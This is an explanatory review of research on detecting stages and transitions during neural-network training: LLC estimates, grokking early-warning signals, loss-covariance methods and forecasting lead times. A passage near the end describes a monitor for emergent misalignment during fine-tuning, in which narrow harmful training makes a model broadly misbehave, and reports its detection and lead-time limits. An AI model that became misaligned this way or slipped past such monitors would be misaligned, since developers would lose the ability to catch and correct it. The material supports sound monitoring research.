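In its first 900 steps, the language model learned bigrams, meaning which token tends to follow which. Hoogland and colleagues compared its predictions with the frequencies of token pairs in the training data. The two were closest around step 900, when the model was 0.3 nats short of the best possible score. The vocabulary has 5,000 tokens, so many words are split into pieces, and the model learned pairs such as "des" and "ire". Hoogland and colleagues think this small vocabulary may have made the pause after this stage unusually prominent, because individual pairs are much rarer with a larger one. The pause could therefore be harder to find in commercial models, which have larger vocabularies.

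During LM2 the model began to use the positions of tokens. Hoogland and colleagues found that setting its position information to zero barely changed the loss before step 900 but raised it afterwards. By step 6,400 the vectors that encode positions lay close to a line, with one direction accounting for 94 per cent of their variation. The researchers suggest that this makes it easier for one head to attend to several recent tokens. During the same stage, the model got better at finishing common sequences of three and four tokens, such as the fragments that spell "Linux". To check that this was more than a general gain from having more context, the researchers compared the loss on 1,000 common sequences with the loss at the same position in ordinary text.

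The next two stages, LM3 and LM4, cover the formation of induction heads, which depend on first-layer heads that attend to the previous token. To find these first-layer heads, Hoogland and colleagues ran the model on 10,000 sequences of random tokens and measured how much attention each head gave to the token just before the last one. This score rose for two first-layer heads over both stages. In LM4, two second-layer heads also began to attend to the earlier occurrence of a repeated token, and the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens widened. The model now predicted the rest of "Dursley" better once the name had appeared. The LLC curve thus divides the formation of one mechanism into two stages, although the first-layer heads developed during both.

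The heads that would later form the mechanism began to read from and write to a shared part of the model's internal state even earlier, near the start of LM2.

The timing differs from what Olsson and colleagues reported. At about 100,000 tokens per step, LM4 ended after roughly 1.7 billion tokens, whereas their window ran from 2.5 to 5 billion. Hoogland and colleagues expect that a different architecture, data set or learning rate could produce a different sequence of stages.

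LM5 covers two-thirds of the run, and none of their measures changed significantly during this stage. The loss still fell by 0.34 nats, almost as much as it did while the induction heads were forming. The model must have learned something in those 33,000 steps, perhaps many small things that neither the LLC nor the measures detected.

### The regression model

The regression model also first learned the best prediction it could make without context. The hidden rules average out to zero, so a model that knows nothing about the current rule should always predict zero. Shortly after the end of LR1, the average squared prediction fell to about 0.1, compared with about 4.1 for the correct answers. Hoogland and colleagues also trained models on a fixed set of rules, whose average is not exactly zero. Their predictions came closer to those of the set's average rule than to zero, which suggests that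 models learn the average rule at this point.

LR2, the stage in which the model learned to infer the rule from the examples, accounts for most of the drop in loss and for the largest change in λ in either model. Hoogland and colleagues measured this ability in two parts. The improvement between the first and fourth examples mostly reflects how well the model locates the rule, and the improvement between the fourth and eighth reflects how well it refines its estimate. At first the model got better on early examples and temporarily worse on later ones. Refinement stopped improving at about step 23,000, while the ability to locate the rule kept improving until the end of the run.

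Tests on inputs of unusual size suggest that LR2 may contain smaller stages. Between steps 1,000 and 4,000, the model's predictions for such inputs shrank rapidly, as if it were falling back on the typical rule. Its predictions for moderately unusual inputs then recovered by step 23,000. λ rises throughout this period, and the procedure places no stage boundary within it.

In LR3 and LR4 the model kept improving slightly on typical sequences, but it got worse at in-context learning when the inputs had more than about three times their usual variance. Its layer normalization changed at the same time. Layer normalization, which occurs at several points in a transformer, standardizes the internal state and then multiplies each dimension by a learned weight. Many of the weights in the last layer normalization shrank to zero, so the model came to read its answer from a handful of the 64 dimensions.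 In LR4 this collapse spread to earlier layers. Even if the LLC detects a loss of robustness like this one, that doesn't show whether the loss matters for safety.

The final stage, LR5, lasted 180,000 steps, and Hoogland and colleagues again found no significant change in the model.

### How well the stages hold up

The stages recur across training runs with different random seeds. Hoogland and colleagues trained each model five times, varying the initial parameters and the order of the data. All five language models went through LM1 to LM4, and in three of them the procedure split LM5 into two stages. All five regression models went through LR1 to LR5 with very little variation. The stages are therefore not an accident of one run, but the five runs used the same architecture and data set, so they don't show whether the stages recur when either changes.

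Some changes in the table are no larger than the noise in the estimates. For the regression model, repeated estimates with different random seeds had a standard deviation of about 4.2, averaged over training. The rise of 3.56 in LR5 is smaller than that, although some of the error may cancel between checkpoints because the sampler reuses the same noise at each one. The falls of 12.3 and 44.1 are about three and ten times the standard deviation. The language model's fall of 1.57 in LM3 is small compared with the other changes, and the best evidence that it is real is that the stage appeared in all five runs.

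In the regression model, the boundaries at steps 1,000 and 40,000 are clearly visible in the loss, so the LLC adds only the two at 126,000 and 320,000. In the language model, the loss curve shows much less, and the LLC adds more.

Hoogland and colleagues also tested the Hessian, the obvious alternative to the LLC, by computing its trace and largest eigenvalues over the same regression run. These statistics showed only one of the four boundaries. Curvature and the LLC rose together at first, but from about step 20,000 the curvature fell while the LLC kept rising. Around step 120,000 the curvature began to rise again as the LLC was falling. The comparison shows that the two measures respond to different things, but it takes the LLC's own boundaries as the standard, and they didn't run it on the language model, where the loss is less informative. The case for trusting the LLC therefore rests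 on the changes found inside the model.

Hoogland and colleagues drew the boundaries first and then searched for changes that matched them. Because a model changes in many ways at once early in training, a determined search would probably find something in almost any interval. This objection is weakest for the induction stages, since Olsson and colleagues had defined the main scores two years earlier. It is stronger for the collapse of layer normalization, which the researchers noticed during the analysis. A stricter test would fix the measures in advance and check whether they change more at the LLC's boundaries than at randomly placed ones.

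### When the coefficient falls

The LLC fell in three of the ten stages, LM3, LR3 and LR4. In the regression model, it lost 56 of the 170 it had gained. The estimated LLC also fell between steps 400 and 900 in a one-layer language model that Hoogland and colleagues trained for comparison. One-layer models cannot build induction heads, so the LLC can fall without them. In both language models, the fall came before a bump in the loss.

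In all three stages the loss and the LLC fell together, which the usual account of the theory doesn't explain. If a network moves from solution A to solution B, and B has both a lower loss and a lower λ, then both terms of the free energy, nL and λ log n, are smaller for B at any value of n. A Bayesian learner would prefer B from the start, so there would be no critical amount of data at which it switches from A. The theory of deep linear networks doesn't explain these stages either, since those networks learn progressively more complex approximations of their data.

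The formula leaves out smaller terms in the free energy, which could change the comparison. Hoogland and colleagues think the explanation may instead be a difference between SGD and Bayesian learning. For example, SGD can only reach settings close to where it already is, so it might find a complicated solution first and simplify it later. They call a full theoretical account an open problem.

They do have a candidate mechanism for the fall in λ in the regression model. When a weight in the final layer normalization reaches zero, the corresponding dimension of the internal state no longer affects the output. The next layer's weights for that dimension then matter only through their product with a bias, and if the bias is also zero, those weights don't matter at all. Each parameter that goes from a quadratic effect on the loss to none lowers λ by 1/2, so the fall of 44.1 in LR4 is equivalent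 to about 88 of the model's 51,717 parameters dropping out of use.

Hoogland and colleagues also noticed that the model did this without any explicit pressure to simplify. They used neither weight decay, which penalizes large weights, nor dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. However, the argument requires the weights to be exactly zero, and in practice many only come close. The researchers don't know whether the collapse accounts for the whole fall. They have no mechanism for LM3, though they suggest that interactions between heads may be involved. The language model was trained with weight decay, which may have contributed.

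When the sampler is pulled strongly toward the checkpoint, a fall in curvature can look like a fall in λ. This cannot explain the fall in LR4, because the Hessian statistics were rising then. The sampler's settings also distorted the estimate less for the regression model. By the same calculation as before, a direction with a loss of exactly w² would contribute about 0.45 to that model's estimate, close to the correct 0.5, but only 0.15 to the language model's. An estimator artifact is harder to rule out for LM3, because the fall is tiny, the settings distort the estimate more, and nobody measured the curvature.

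An alarm that responded only to increases in λ would have missed the start of the induction mechanism in LM3 and the loss of robustness in LR3 and LR4, so a monitor needs to detect decreases too.

### From "drives" to "and"

The study appeared in 2024 as *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*. A later revision was retitled to claim that loss landscape degeneracy "drives" stagewise development, but by the August 2025 revision, "and" had replaced "drives" in the title. The newer title fits the evidence better, because the study shows that changes in λ coincide with changes in the model. The paper now describes this as preliminary evidence for a link and calls for future work to establish whether the link is causal.

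At least three causal explanations fit the data. Degeneracy could steer training, with SGD favoring simpler solutions much as a Bayesian learner does. The model could instead reorganize for other reasons and change the geometry as a by-product, as when layer-normalization weights shrink and leave other parameters unused. Or a third factor, such as the structure of the training data, could cause both. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to intervene on the geometry and see whether the model's development changed. They would also need a better theory of how Bayesian learning relates to SGD.

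Developers could use the LLC as a warning signal even if degeneracy doesn't steer development. But the causal question affects how widely the result is likely to apply. If degeneracy does steer development, there is reason to expect the LLC to change at important moments in any network. If it is only a by-product, the LLC may not change during some reorganizations, and developers would have to check each new kind of model separately.

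The LLC can reveal a change in a network that nobody has described yet, although someone then has to interpret it. Other measures of hidden progress have usually required researchers to understand the mechanism beforehand. Hoogland and colleagues expect pauses in a whole model's LLC curve to separate only large-scale changes, such as the arrival of in-context learning.

### Later work

The closest replication, also in a small setting, is *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, which reports a common sequence of stages in a transformer trained to sort lists and in several variations of it. The attention heads first divide the vocabulary between them. Later, one head specializes in suppressing copies instead, and the measures reach a turning point at this switch. But the researchers placed the boundaries partly by eye, looking at changes in the heads' weights as well as in the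 loss and the complexity measures. If they had placed boundaries only at peaks and troughs, they would have missed an intermediate stage in which the heads overlap. Their procedure therefore loses some of the automation that makes the LLC attractive for monitoring.

*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) studies a larger model, Pythia-14M, with about 14 million parameters. The public checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 10,000 were too far apart to show induction heads forming, so the researchers trained a new copy and saved it every 100 steps for the first 20,000. Instead of the LLC, they tracked how strongly the model's losses on different tokens vary together when a sampler perturbs the parameters. This influence between repeated groups of tokens grew as induction heads formed, and the heads' induction scores began to rise just before the influence did. The result supports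 the idea that sampling around a checkpoint can reveal the transition in a more ordinary language model, but it doesn't test whether the LLC curve has the same stages there. Hoogland and colleagues point to a further extension, estimating λ for single parts of a network and on chosen kinds of text to find when individual heads form.

Other researchers have tried to explain the stages without the LLC. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a minimal task and a modified two-layer transformer. They proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional part of the parameter space, and found in experiments that only three of those dimensions account for the appearance of an induction head. The training time until the head emerges grows roughly with the square of the input length. Unlike the free energy formula, this result predicts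 when in training the change happens, but it comes from a much simpler setting than the language model above.

*Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) describes two phases in the training of attention heads. At first all heads compete for the positions in the input that matter most for prediction. Later one head starts learning a new pattern while the others compensate, and the heads end up specialized. The same two phases appeared when the researchers varied the optimizer, the scale of the initial weights and the amount of data. The researchers derive the phases from the gradients of a simplified model whose heads start out nearly identical. If explanations of this kind hold for larger models, the LLC might still detect the stages, but researchers wouldn't need singular learning theory to explain them.

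## Does the signal come before the new ability or only with it?

Researchers found the stages in small transformers by looking back over finished runs. A developer monitoring a run has only the checkpoints saved so far, so it matters when the curve shows a change. A signal that arrives with the new ability lets her notice the change, but only an earlier one gives her time to pause the run, change the data or prepare tests.

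### The delay built into plateaus

Hoogland and colleagues place a stage boundary where the smoothed LLC curve is level. At the newest checkpoint, a developer can't tell a plateau from a brief pause or noise. She needs later checkpoints showing that the curve has taken a new slope before she can conclude that the model passed a boundary. Smoothing makes this harder because it uses estimates from both sides of each point, and the newest point has estimates on only one side.

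The language model's boundary at step 8,500, where LM3 ends and the LLC starts to rise again, illustrates the delay. Suppose the developer saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and wants three points after a boundary before accepting it. Those points come at steps 9,000, 10,000 and 11,000, so she detects the boundary 2,500 steps late. By then the model is 29 per cent of the way through LM4, the stage in which its induction heads form. The delay is a bigger problem at step 6,500, where LM3 begins. The three points after that boundary are at steps 7,000, 8,000 and 9,000, and the last already belongs to LM4, so she would never confirm that LM3 had begun.

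The delay depends on how fast the estimate moves relative to its noise, and she wouldn't improve that by saving checkpoints more often. With one every 100 steps, as in most of Hoogland and colleagues' own analysis, she would have three points after only 300 steps. But the LLC rises by 8.62 over the 8,500 steps of LM4, or about 0.1 per 100 steps on average, so each extra point is weak evidence that the slope has changed.

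A late alarm can still be useful. LM4 lasts until step 17,000, so an alarm at step 11,000 would leave 6,000 steps in which in-context learning is still improving. But the plateau method can't signal a stage before it starts. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) therefore describes this use of the LLC as retrospective.

### Changes inside the model before its outputs change

There is some evidence that a transition starts inside a model well before it affects behaviour. In the language model, the heads that later formed the induction mechanism began to interact near the start of stage LM2, about 7,600 steps before the start of stage LM4, when in-context learning improved.

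Hoogland and colleagues found that lead by measuring how particular heads interact, not by tracking the LLC, and they knew which heads mattered because they had the finished model. The LLC rose during LM2, but the model was learning several other things at the time, and a single number can't separate the contribution of a few heads from the rest.

The other evidence is a 2023 reply to Samin, in which Murfet wrote that in his group's limited experience, measures such as the learning coefficient seemed to show that a transition was under way earlier than the loss did, for example in the toy network with the polygons. He gave no figures. He also guessed that the information needed to understand a new structure is present at the transition itself, so researchers would not have to retrace its formation step by step. If he is right, a developer would not need advance warning to identify a change,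 but would still need it to prevent one.

### Hidden progress before grokking

The best-studied cases of hidden progress come from grokking, in which a network fits its training examples perfectly, fails on new ones for thousands of steps, and then rather suddenly generalizes. The usual task is modular arithmetic, such as adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 97. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) summarizes how Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 what a one-layer transformer learns on this task. It converts the numbers into waves and combines them with a trigonometric identity. Nanda and colleagues divided training into memorization, formation of the general algorithm, and cleanup, and the network still fails on new examples while it is forming the algorithm.

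Truong and colleagues looked for a sign of this progress that doesn't require knowing the algorithm. They ran a probe set through the network, recorded the internal state just before the output layer, and measured how evenly its variation was spread over the available dimensions. This measure, the spectral entropy, is 1 when the spread is even and 0 when all the variation lies along one direction. In all ten random seeds it fell below about 0.61 before accuracy on new examples reached 99 per cent, on average 1,020 steps earlier. When they prevented the fall by mixing the network's representations, generalization came about 5,000 steps later than usual.

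Truong and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts the remaining time until grokking, with an average lead of 12,370 steps. Its 95 per cent interval is 6,000 steps either way, so it would give a developer only a rough idea of when grokking will happen. The threshold was 0.655 on a different task, combining permutations of five objects, so a developer would have to watch a task grok before she knew its threshold. In simpler networks without attention, the entropy collapsed but no grokking followed, so a monitor would have raised a false alarm.

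*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) reports longer lead times on SCAN, a task of translating simple commands into sequences of actions. The signal is the commutator defect, which measures how much the result of two gradient steps depends on their order. It spiked before generalization in 11 of the 12 runs that grokked. The lead time was 53 per cent of the time to grokking at the fastest learning rate and 97 per cent at the slowest, where grokking took about 115,000 steps.

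Such a long lead gives a developer little idea of when the event will come, because the spike appears only 2.6 per cent of the way to it. The formula fitted to these runs doesn't help. With the published coefficients, it gives a lead of about 140,000 steps for a run that groks at step 115,000, which would put the spike before the start of training. Only one of the 13 runs failed to grok, which is too few to estimate how often the defect spikes when no generalization follows.

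Howe tested this second kind of error on 466 grokking runs, including some in which the network never generalized. A forecaster that combined several features gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, about 60 per cent of the delay between memorization and generalization. The warning collapsed on runs in which Howe altered the training recipe, for example by holding the size of the weights fixed. These alterations disrupted the features that had kept false alarms low. Another probe, which needed no labels, at first seemed to give a lead of 34,200 steps. But in a confirmation test with criteria fixed in advance, it raised alarms on new runs that could not generalize, and Howe concluded that it had mostly been detecting the alterations.

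The same measure can also change before one transition but only during another. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, tracked an exponent that describes the distribution of eigenvalues in each layer's weight matrix. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the exponent dropped sharply as grokking began, so it gave no early warning. When they extended training to ten million steps, the network lost its ability to handle new examples while it still fitted the training data perfectly. The exponent fell further before that collapse.

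### Why some transitions give no warning

Physics suggests a reason for these differences, because two kinds of phase transition differ in how much warning precedes them. In a first-order transition, such as the melting of ice, the slope of the free energy jumps as the temperature or another control variable passes the transition point. In a second-order transition, the slope is continuous there but the second derivative jumps.

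A system near a stable resting point behaves like a ball near the bottom of a bowl. If something displaces the ball a little, a restoring force proportional to the bowl's curvature k pulls it back. The displacement shrinks as e^(−kt), so recovery takes a time of about 1/k. If random noise keeps jostling the ball, the variance of its position is also proportional to 1/k.

As a second-order transition approaches, the bowl flattens and k goes to zero. When k has fallen from 1 to 0.01, the ball takes a hundred times as long to recover and the variance of its position is a hundred times larger. Climate researchers and ecologists look for this effect, called critical slowing down, as a sign of approaching tipping points. They can detect it without knowing what the system will turn into. A network that behaved this way would fluctuate more and recover more slowly from disturbances before it reorganized.

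In a first-order transition, the lowest point switches from one minimum to another, and neither minimum needs to flatten. A system in the first minimum still recovers from small disturbances as quickly as ever when the second becomes deeper, so its fluctuations don't signal the change in advance.

The Bayesian transition that motivates the LLC is first-order. In the earlier example with a simple and an accurate solution, the slope of the free energy with respect to n drops abruptly from about 0.100 to 0.091 when the accurate solution takes over, at about 31,000 examples. But the simple solution's loss and λ are the same at 10,000 examples as at 30,000, so measuring them repeatedly would not show that the switch was coming. A developer could calculate when it would happen only if she already knew the accurate solution's loss and λ. So the theory gives her a reason to expect the LLC to change,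 but not to expect it to change before the switch.

Metastable systems are a partial exception. They can stay in the first bowl for a long time after the second has become deeper, until a random fluctuation carries them over the barrier between the two. In many materials this happens by nucleation, in which a small patch of the new phase forms and then spreads. Detecting the patch would give some notice, though only after the transition had started.

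*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) presents a minimal model of grokking in which barriers trap the network in low-accuracy states until the noise of SGD knocks it out. The logarithm of the waiting time grows in proportion to the batch size divided by the learning rate, so larger batches or lower learning rates make the wait much longer. If this is right, a developer might estimate the typical wait from the training settings, but the moment of escape in any one run would depend on chance.

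*Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) instead treats grokking as a critical point, the kind of transition at which critical slowing down occurs, and estimates its scaling exponents from collections of independent training runs. It acknowledges that there is no established way to match the quantities in this kind of analysis, such as temperature, to those of a training run. The two accounts differ on whether grokking, the most heavily studied example, should give any warning, and both extend the physics of large systems to networks that are not in equilibrium. A developer has even less basis for knowing which kind of transition to expect for an ability nobody has seen form.

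Critical slowing down is also hard to detect in neural networks because their loss landscapes are degenerate, with many directions that have almost no restoring force at any time. A monitor has to distinguish the few directions where the restoring force has recently weakened from the many where it was always weak.

### Watching losses move together

Max Hennick and Guillaume Corlouer (2026), in *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, propose a way to look for such directions with little compute. They start from the idea that a new ability affects many samples in a systematic way. SGD has to find a direction that lowers the loss on all those samples before it can move the parameters far along it. While it is still making small moves in that direction, the losses should start to fluctuate together, even though none of them has fallen much.

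The method has five steps.

1. Choose a probe set, for example 1,000 samples of text.
2. At regular intervals during training, compute the loss on each sample separately, and keep the most recent recordings in a sliding window.
3. Form the covariance matrix of these losses. The entry for samples i and j shows how strongly their losses rose and fell together within the window.
4. Compute the matrix's eigenvalues. Each belongs to a pattern of samples whose losses move together, and its size is the variance of that shared movement.
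5. Track the variance of the eigenvalues, which Hennick and Corlouer call the spectral heat capacity, and the participation ratio, which is roughly the number of patterns active at once.

If the losses of four samples fluctuate independently and equally, the eigenvalues might be 1, 1, 1 and 1, with a variance of 0 and a participation ratio of 4. If the losses then begin to move together, the eigenvalues might become 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The total fluctuation is the same, but the participation ratio falls to about 1.2 and the variance rises to 2.43, a spike that serves as the warning signal.

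The order in which the heat capacity and the participation ratio change gives some information about the kind of transition. If the heat capacity spikes first, training is passing through a bottleneck in which one direction dominates, and others become active afterwards. If the participation ratio rises first, several directions have softened at once, and one of them later becomes dominant.

Hennick and Corlouer accept that a first-order transition with no precursor is impossible to detect early. They rely on the interval between when SGD finds a new direction and when the parameters have moved far enough along it for the ability to work. Deep linear networks have such an interval because they first rotate to line up with a new direction, which barely affects the loss, and then grow along it. The heat capacity detected the rotation before the growth.

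They tested the method on deep linear networks, grokking, the formation of induction heads, and emergent misalignment, a wider range of settings than the LLC stage studies cover. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data makes a model behave badly much more broadly, though researchers dispute how to interpret this. In each setting, they reproduced a transition that they could also detect directly and compared its position with that of the spike. They report that the heat capacity gave an early signal in all four, essentially without tuning.

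However, the researchers knew in every case that a transition would occur and roughly where to look, so they tested whether a spike accompanies a known transition, not whether a developer who sees a spike should expect one. The work is a preprint, and Howe points out that it reports no lead time, no false-alarm rate and no comparison with simpler signals. The label-free probe that failed in Howe's own tests was also a spectral measure, though a different one. Its failure doesn't refute this method, but it shows that an impressive lead can vanish once a researcher counts false alarms.

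The heat capacity can also rise without a transition. If a model learns a skill gradually, the losses on the relevant samples fall together throughout, and one eigenvalue can still outgrow the rest. Doubling the size of every fluctuation multiplies the heat capacity by 16 and leaves the participation ratio unchanged, so a change in learning rate or batch size might cause a false alarm. The method also needs a probe set that tests the new ability.

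*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, an earlier paper, found the opposite order, with the heads' induction scores beginning to rise slightly *before* the shared variation in the losses did. It measured fluctuations from sampling around saved checkpoints rather than from training itself, so the two results can both be right. Still, it is unsafe to assume that covariation always comes first.

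### Cost and purpose compared with the LLC

The covariance method takes far less computation than estimating the LLC. For Hoogland and colleagues' language model, one LLC estimate took 4,000 gradient computations. Hennick and Corlouer's method needs only the losses on the probe set at each recording and the arithmetic for the covariance matrix, with no gradients beyond those that training already computes. It also has no sampler to calibrate, except in a version for the first few steps of training, which samples random parameter settings around a checkpoint because there aren't yet enough recordings to fill the window.

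Researchers can estimate the LLC on any saved checkpoint and compare its geometry with that of another, which makes it a good tool for dividing a finished run into stages. The covariance method follows the path SGD takes, so it needs frequent recordings during training, and it doesn't measure how degenerate a solution is. But its leading eigenvector shows which samples are moving together, and a developer can read those samples for clues to what the model is learning. Developers could reasonably run the covariance method throughout training and estimate the LLC only around the steps where the heat capacity spikes. That would reduce the computation needed for the LLC, but it would still miss any transition that didn't cause a spike.

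### Scoring a forecast

A fair test of lead time has to include runs in which the ability never appears. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language with repeated passages, using the same settings but different random seeds. The models began to copy repeated text reliably between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The early signal was the formation of a previous-token head, which an induction head depends on. In every run this head formed first, with a median lead of 975 steps, or about 15 per cent of the training steps before the ability appeared.

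Howe compared this with the best possible alarm based on the training loss, with its threshold chosen in hindsight. Both alarms ranked the runs from earliest to latest equally well, with a rank correlation of 0.977. But the loss alarm had a median lead of only 50 steps, because it was detecting the change as it happened. A signal can therefore correlate almost perfectly with the timing of a transition and still give no useful warning, which is a reason for caution about studies that report only such a correlation.

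To count false alarms, Howe trained 15 models that could not develop induction, either because their data contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. None set off the alarm. Howe then designed a language in which attending to the previous token is useful even without induction. In this language, the alarm went off in all ten models that could not develop induction. Howe removed these false alarms by also requiring an early behavioural sign of copying, and the median lead for models that did develop induction was then 1,900 steps.

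The gap between the alarm and the ability also depends on the training settings. Halving the learning rate lengthened it by a factor of 2.27, and halving the batch size by 2.35. The ratio between the step where the ability appeared and the alarm step was more stable. It was about 1.19 across 80 runs, so an alarm at step 6,000 would predict the ability at around step 7,140. Howe set a range around this ratio in advance and tested it on five new runs with a different learning rate, and all five fell inside it.

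This is the best-measured lead time for any ability in this literature, although it comes from a single-author preprint on small models. Howe could use previous-token heads as an alarm only because researchers had already worked out how induction heads are built. The LLC was meant to make such prior knowledge unnecessary, and for most abilities that would worry a developer, nobody knows the precursor. Public checkpoints of larger models show the same order of events but are too far apart to measure the gap. In OLMo-2, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, the precursor had formed by 1 billion training tokens and copying had not, and the next checkpoint in the comparison was at 21 billion.

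### Detection without lead time

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for larger models, of 7 to 9 billion parameters, that gave an accurate signal but not an early one. They defined seven directions in a model's internal state, for traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, by comparing its states under system prompts that embody each trait with those under prompts that contradict it. Every ten steps of fine-tuning, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and measured how far its average state had moved along each direction. A regression fitted on other fine-tuning runs predicted the rate of misaligned answers from these seven measurements, and the monitor flagged a checkpoint when the predicted rate exceeded 6 per cent.

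On 468 checkpoints from data sets that the regression had not seen, the monitor missed 1.8 per cent of the dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0 per cent of the safe ones. But its median lead time was zero. Of 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came early in four, at the same checkpoint as the misbehaviour in 16, and late in four. Its advantage over testing the model's behaviour directly is that it needs no generated answers and no second model to grade them.

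Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned by training a small add-on to the weights. When they updated all the weights instead, the model's internal state had moved as far as it would by step 10, the first checkpoint after the start, so the size of the movement no longer indicated how far misalignment had progressed.

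## How many transitions go unnoticed?

Nobody knows what fraction of a language model's transitions the LLC detects, because nobody has a list of the transitions that occur when a model learns from ordinary text. Hoogland and colleagues started from the stages in the LLC curve and looked for corresponding changes in the model, which tests for false alarms. To test for misses, they would have had to start from known changes and look for each one in the curve. The formation of induction heads is one of the few changes anyone could list.

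The number of transitions counted would also depend on how closely one looked. A single attention head can change quickly while the whole model changes slowly, and learning that looks gradual across a data set may consist of jumps on small parts of it. Hoogland and colleagues expect only "macroscopic" changes to appear as separate stages in the LLC curve. They say that their measures may have missed other interesting changes, or that those changes may have been too small to show, so the five stages they found in each model are a minimum.

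### Many small transitions in one smooth curve

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a network's knowledge comes in discrete pieces, called quanta, which are each either learned or not, and that the network tends to learn the most frequently useful ones first. To show what this would imply, they built an artificial data set of 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network must determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits of a 100-bit string is odd or even. The k-th most common subtask appears with a frequency proportional to 1/k^1.4.

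On each subtask the loss stayed level for a while and then dropped. The drops came at different times, so the average loss fell smoothly. Most of them barely changed the average because their subtasks are rare. The most common subtask makes up about 35 per cent of the examples and the hundredth most common about 0.05 per cent. A network that can only guess has a loss of 0.69 nats, so mastering the first subtask lowers the average loss by about 0.24 nats and mastering the hundredth lowers it by about 0.0004.

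In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) measured the smoothing in a similar experiment with 64 subtasks. The drop in the combined loss was 22.6 times broader than the drop on the median subtask.

Averaging also affects the LLC estimate. Unlike λ itself, the estimate depends on the scale of the loss when the pull toward the checkpoint is strong. With the settings for the two-layer language model, a weight adds about 0.49 to the estimate if moving it by w raises the loss by 100w² on every token, but only about 0.02 if it does so on one token in a thousand. The LLC rose by 8.62 while the induction heads formed. Matching that rise would take about 18 weights that affect every token, or more than 400 that affect one in a thousand.

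It is less clear whether real language models learn in quanta. Michaud and colleagues compared the Pythia models, a public family of different sizes, on about 10 million tokens. The loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. This could be because most tokens depend on several quanta or because much of the learning is gradual. They compared finished models, so their results give little evidence about when changes occur within one training run.

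Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked within single runs. They argue that breakthroughs happen throughout training and that averaging the loss conceals most of them. Splitting the loss by token isn't enough, because one token may depend on several abilities that the model learns at different times, so they also split it by direction in parameter space.

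1. At regular intervals, find the direction in which the loss curves most steeply, leaving out directions already collected.
2. For each token, estimate how much of each change in its loss came from the model's movement along each direction.
3. For each direction, group the tokens whose losses changed in a similar way over training.

They first tried this on a model of 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves largely separated the digit positions of the answer, but it didn't isolate the sums that require carrying a one. In the purest group, 51 per cent of the tokens involved a carry, compared with 97 per cent with the split by direction. They then trained a model of 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia and found groups that matched grammatical patterns, such as "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Groups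 based on ordinary loss curves showed breakthroughs only very early in that run.

These results make it likely that smooth stretches of training contain distinct changes, but they don't show how many. In the addition model, 35.5 per cent of the groups had a breakthrough after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off. The test behind this figure finds the point where a group's curve bends most sharply, and every curve has such a point, however gentle the bend. The figure therefore depends on when the bends came and could include groups that improved gradually.

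### Two induction heads, one peak

Large transitions can also appear as one. The two-layer language model has two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7 (layer and head, counted from zero), but both form in a single stage, LM4, of the LLC curve for the whole model.

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) estimated the LLC for one head at a time by letting the sampler move only that head's weights. They could also change the data used to compute the loss. With ordinary training text, the two induction heads ended training with almost the same LLC. With computer code, which is full of repeated names and syntax, head 1:6 had a clearly higher LLC than head 1:7, and its curve peaked several thousand steps later.

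To check that the heads formed at different times, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of one head with its average and measured the in-context learning that remained. With only head 1:7 working normally, in-context learning improved at the time of that head's peak. With only head 1:6, it improved at the later peak. When the sampler moved the weights of both heads together, the curve had one critical point, at the end of the overall improvement in in-context learning. The two transitions merged even though the researchers had chosen the right heads and suitable data.

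The same method uncovered another change that isn't marked as a separate stage. Until about the end of LM3, heads in both layers separately memorize common phrases. Some first-layer heads then start to forget simple phrases and pass information to the second layer, which starts to handle harder patterns such as nested brackets. For example, a first-layer head predicted "ago" in phrases like "years ago" at step 8,500, but by the end of training a second-layer head did this instead. Much of this reorganization happens while the induction heads form, so a developer who had explained LM4 by induction would have had no reason to look for another change.

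### What the probe set leaves out

A weight affects the LLC estimate only if changing it alters the loss on the probe set. If a model has learned to read a cipher and the probe set contains no ciphers, weights used only for that ability don't affect the estimate. The estimate might still change if the model also rearranged weights it uses for other text, but that isn't guaranteed.

The choice of text seems to matter little for detecting large changes. Wang and colleagues recomputed the whole-model LLC on Wikipedia articles, children's stories, scientific abstracts and several human languages. The curves were mostly the original curve shifted up or down, with roughly the same stages. Code was the exception, and it was also the data that separated the two induction heads. So an ordinary probe set is good enough to find the main stages but can be the wrong one for detecting a specialized ability.

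Randomly sampling the training data is a poor way to build a probe set for unknown abilities that are rare. If one text in 100,000 uses an ability, a random probe set of 1,000 texts has about a one per cent chance of containing an example. A probe set of a million texts would contain about ten, but they would barely affect the average loss. No sample of the training data, however large, would reveal an ability that the model acquires but never uses on that data.

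A developer can avoid the dilution by making a separate probe set for each ability she worries about. But this only works for abilities she already suspects might exist, and she can also test for those directly. Probe sets for broad categories, such as code or chemistry, are a reasonable compromise because they require only a rough guess about which area a new ability might fall in.

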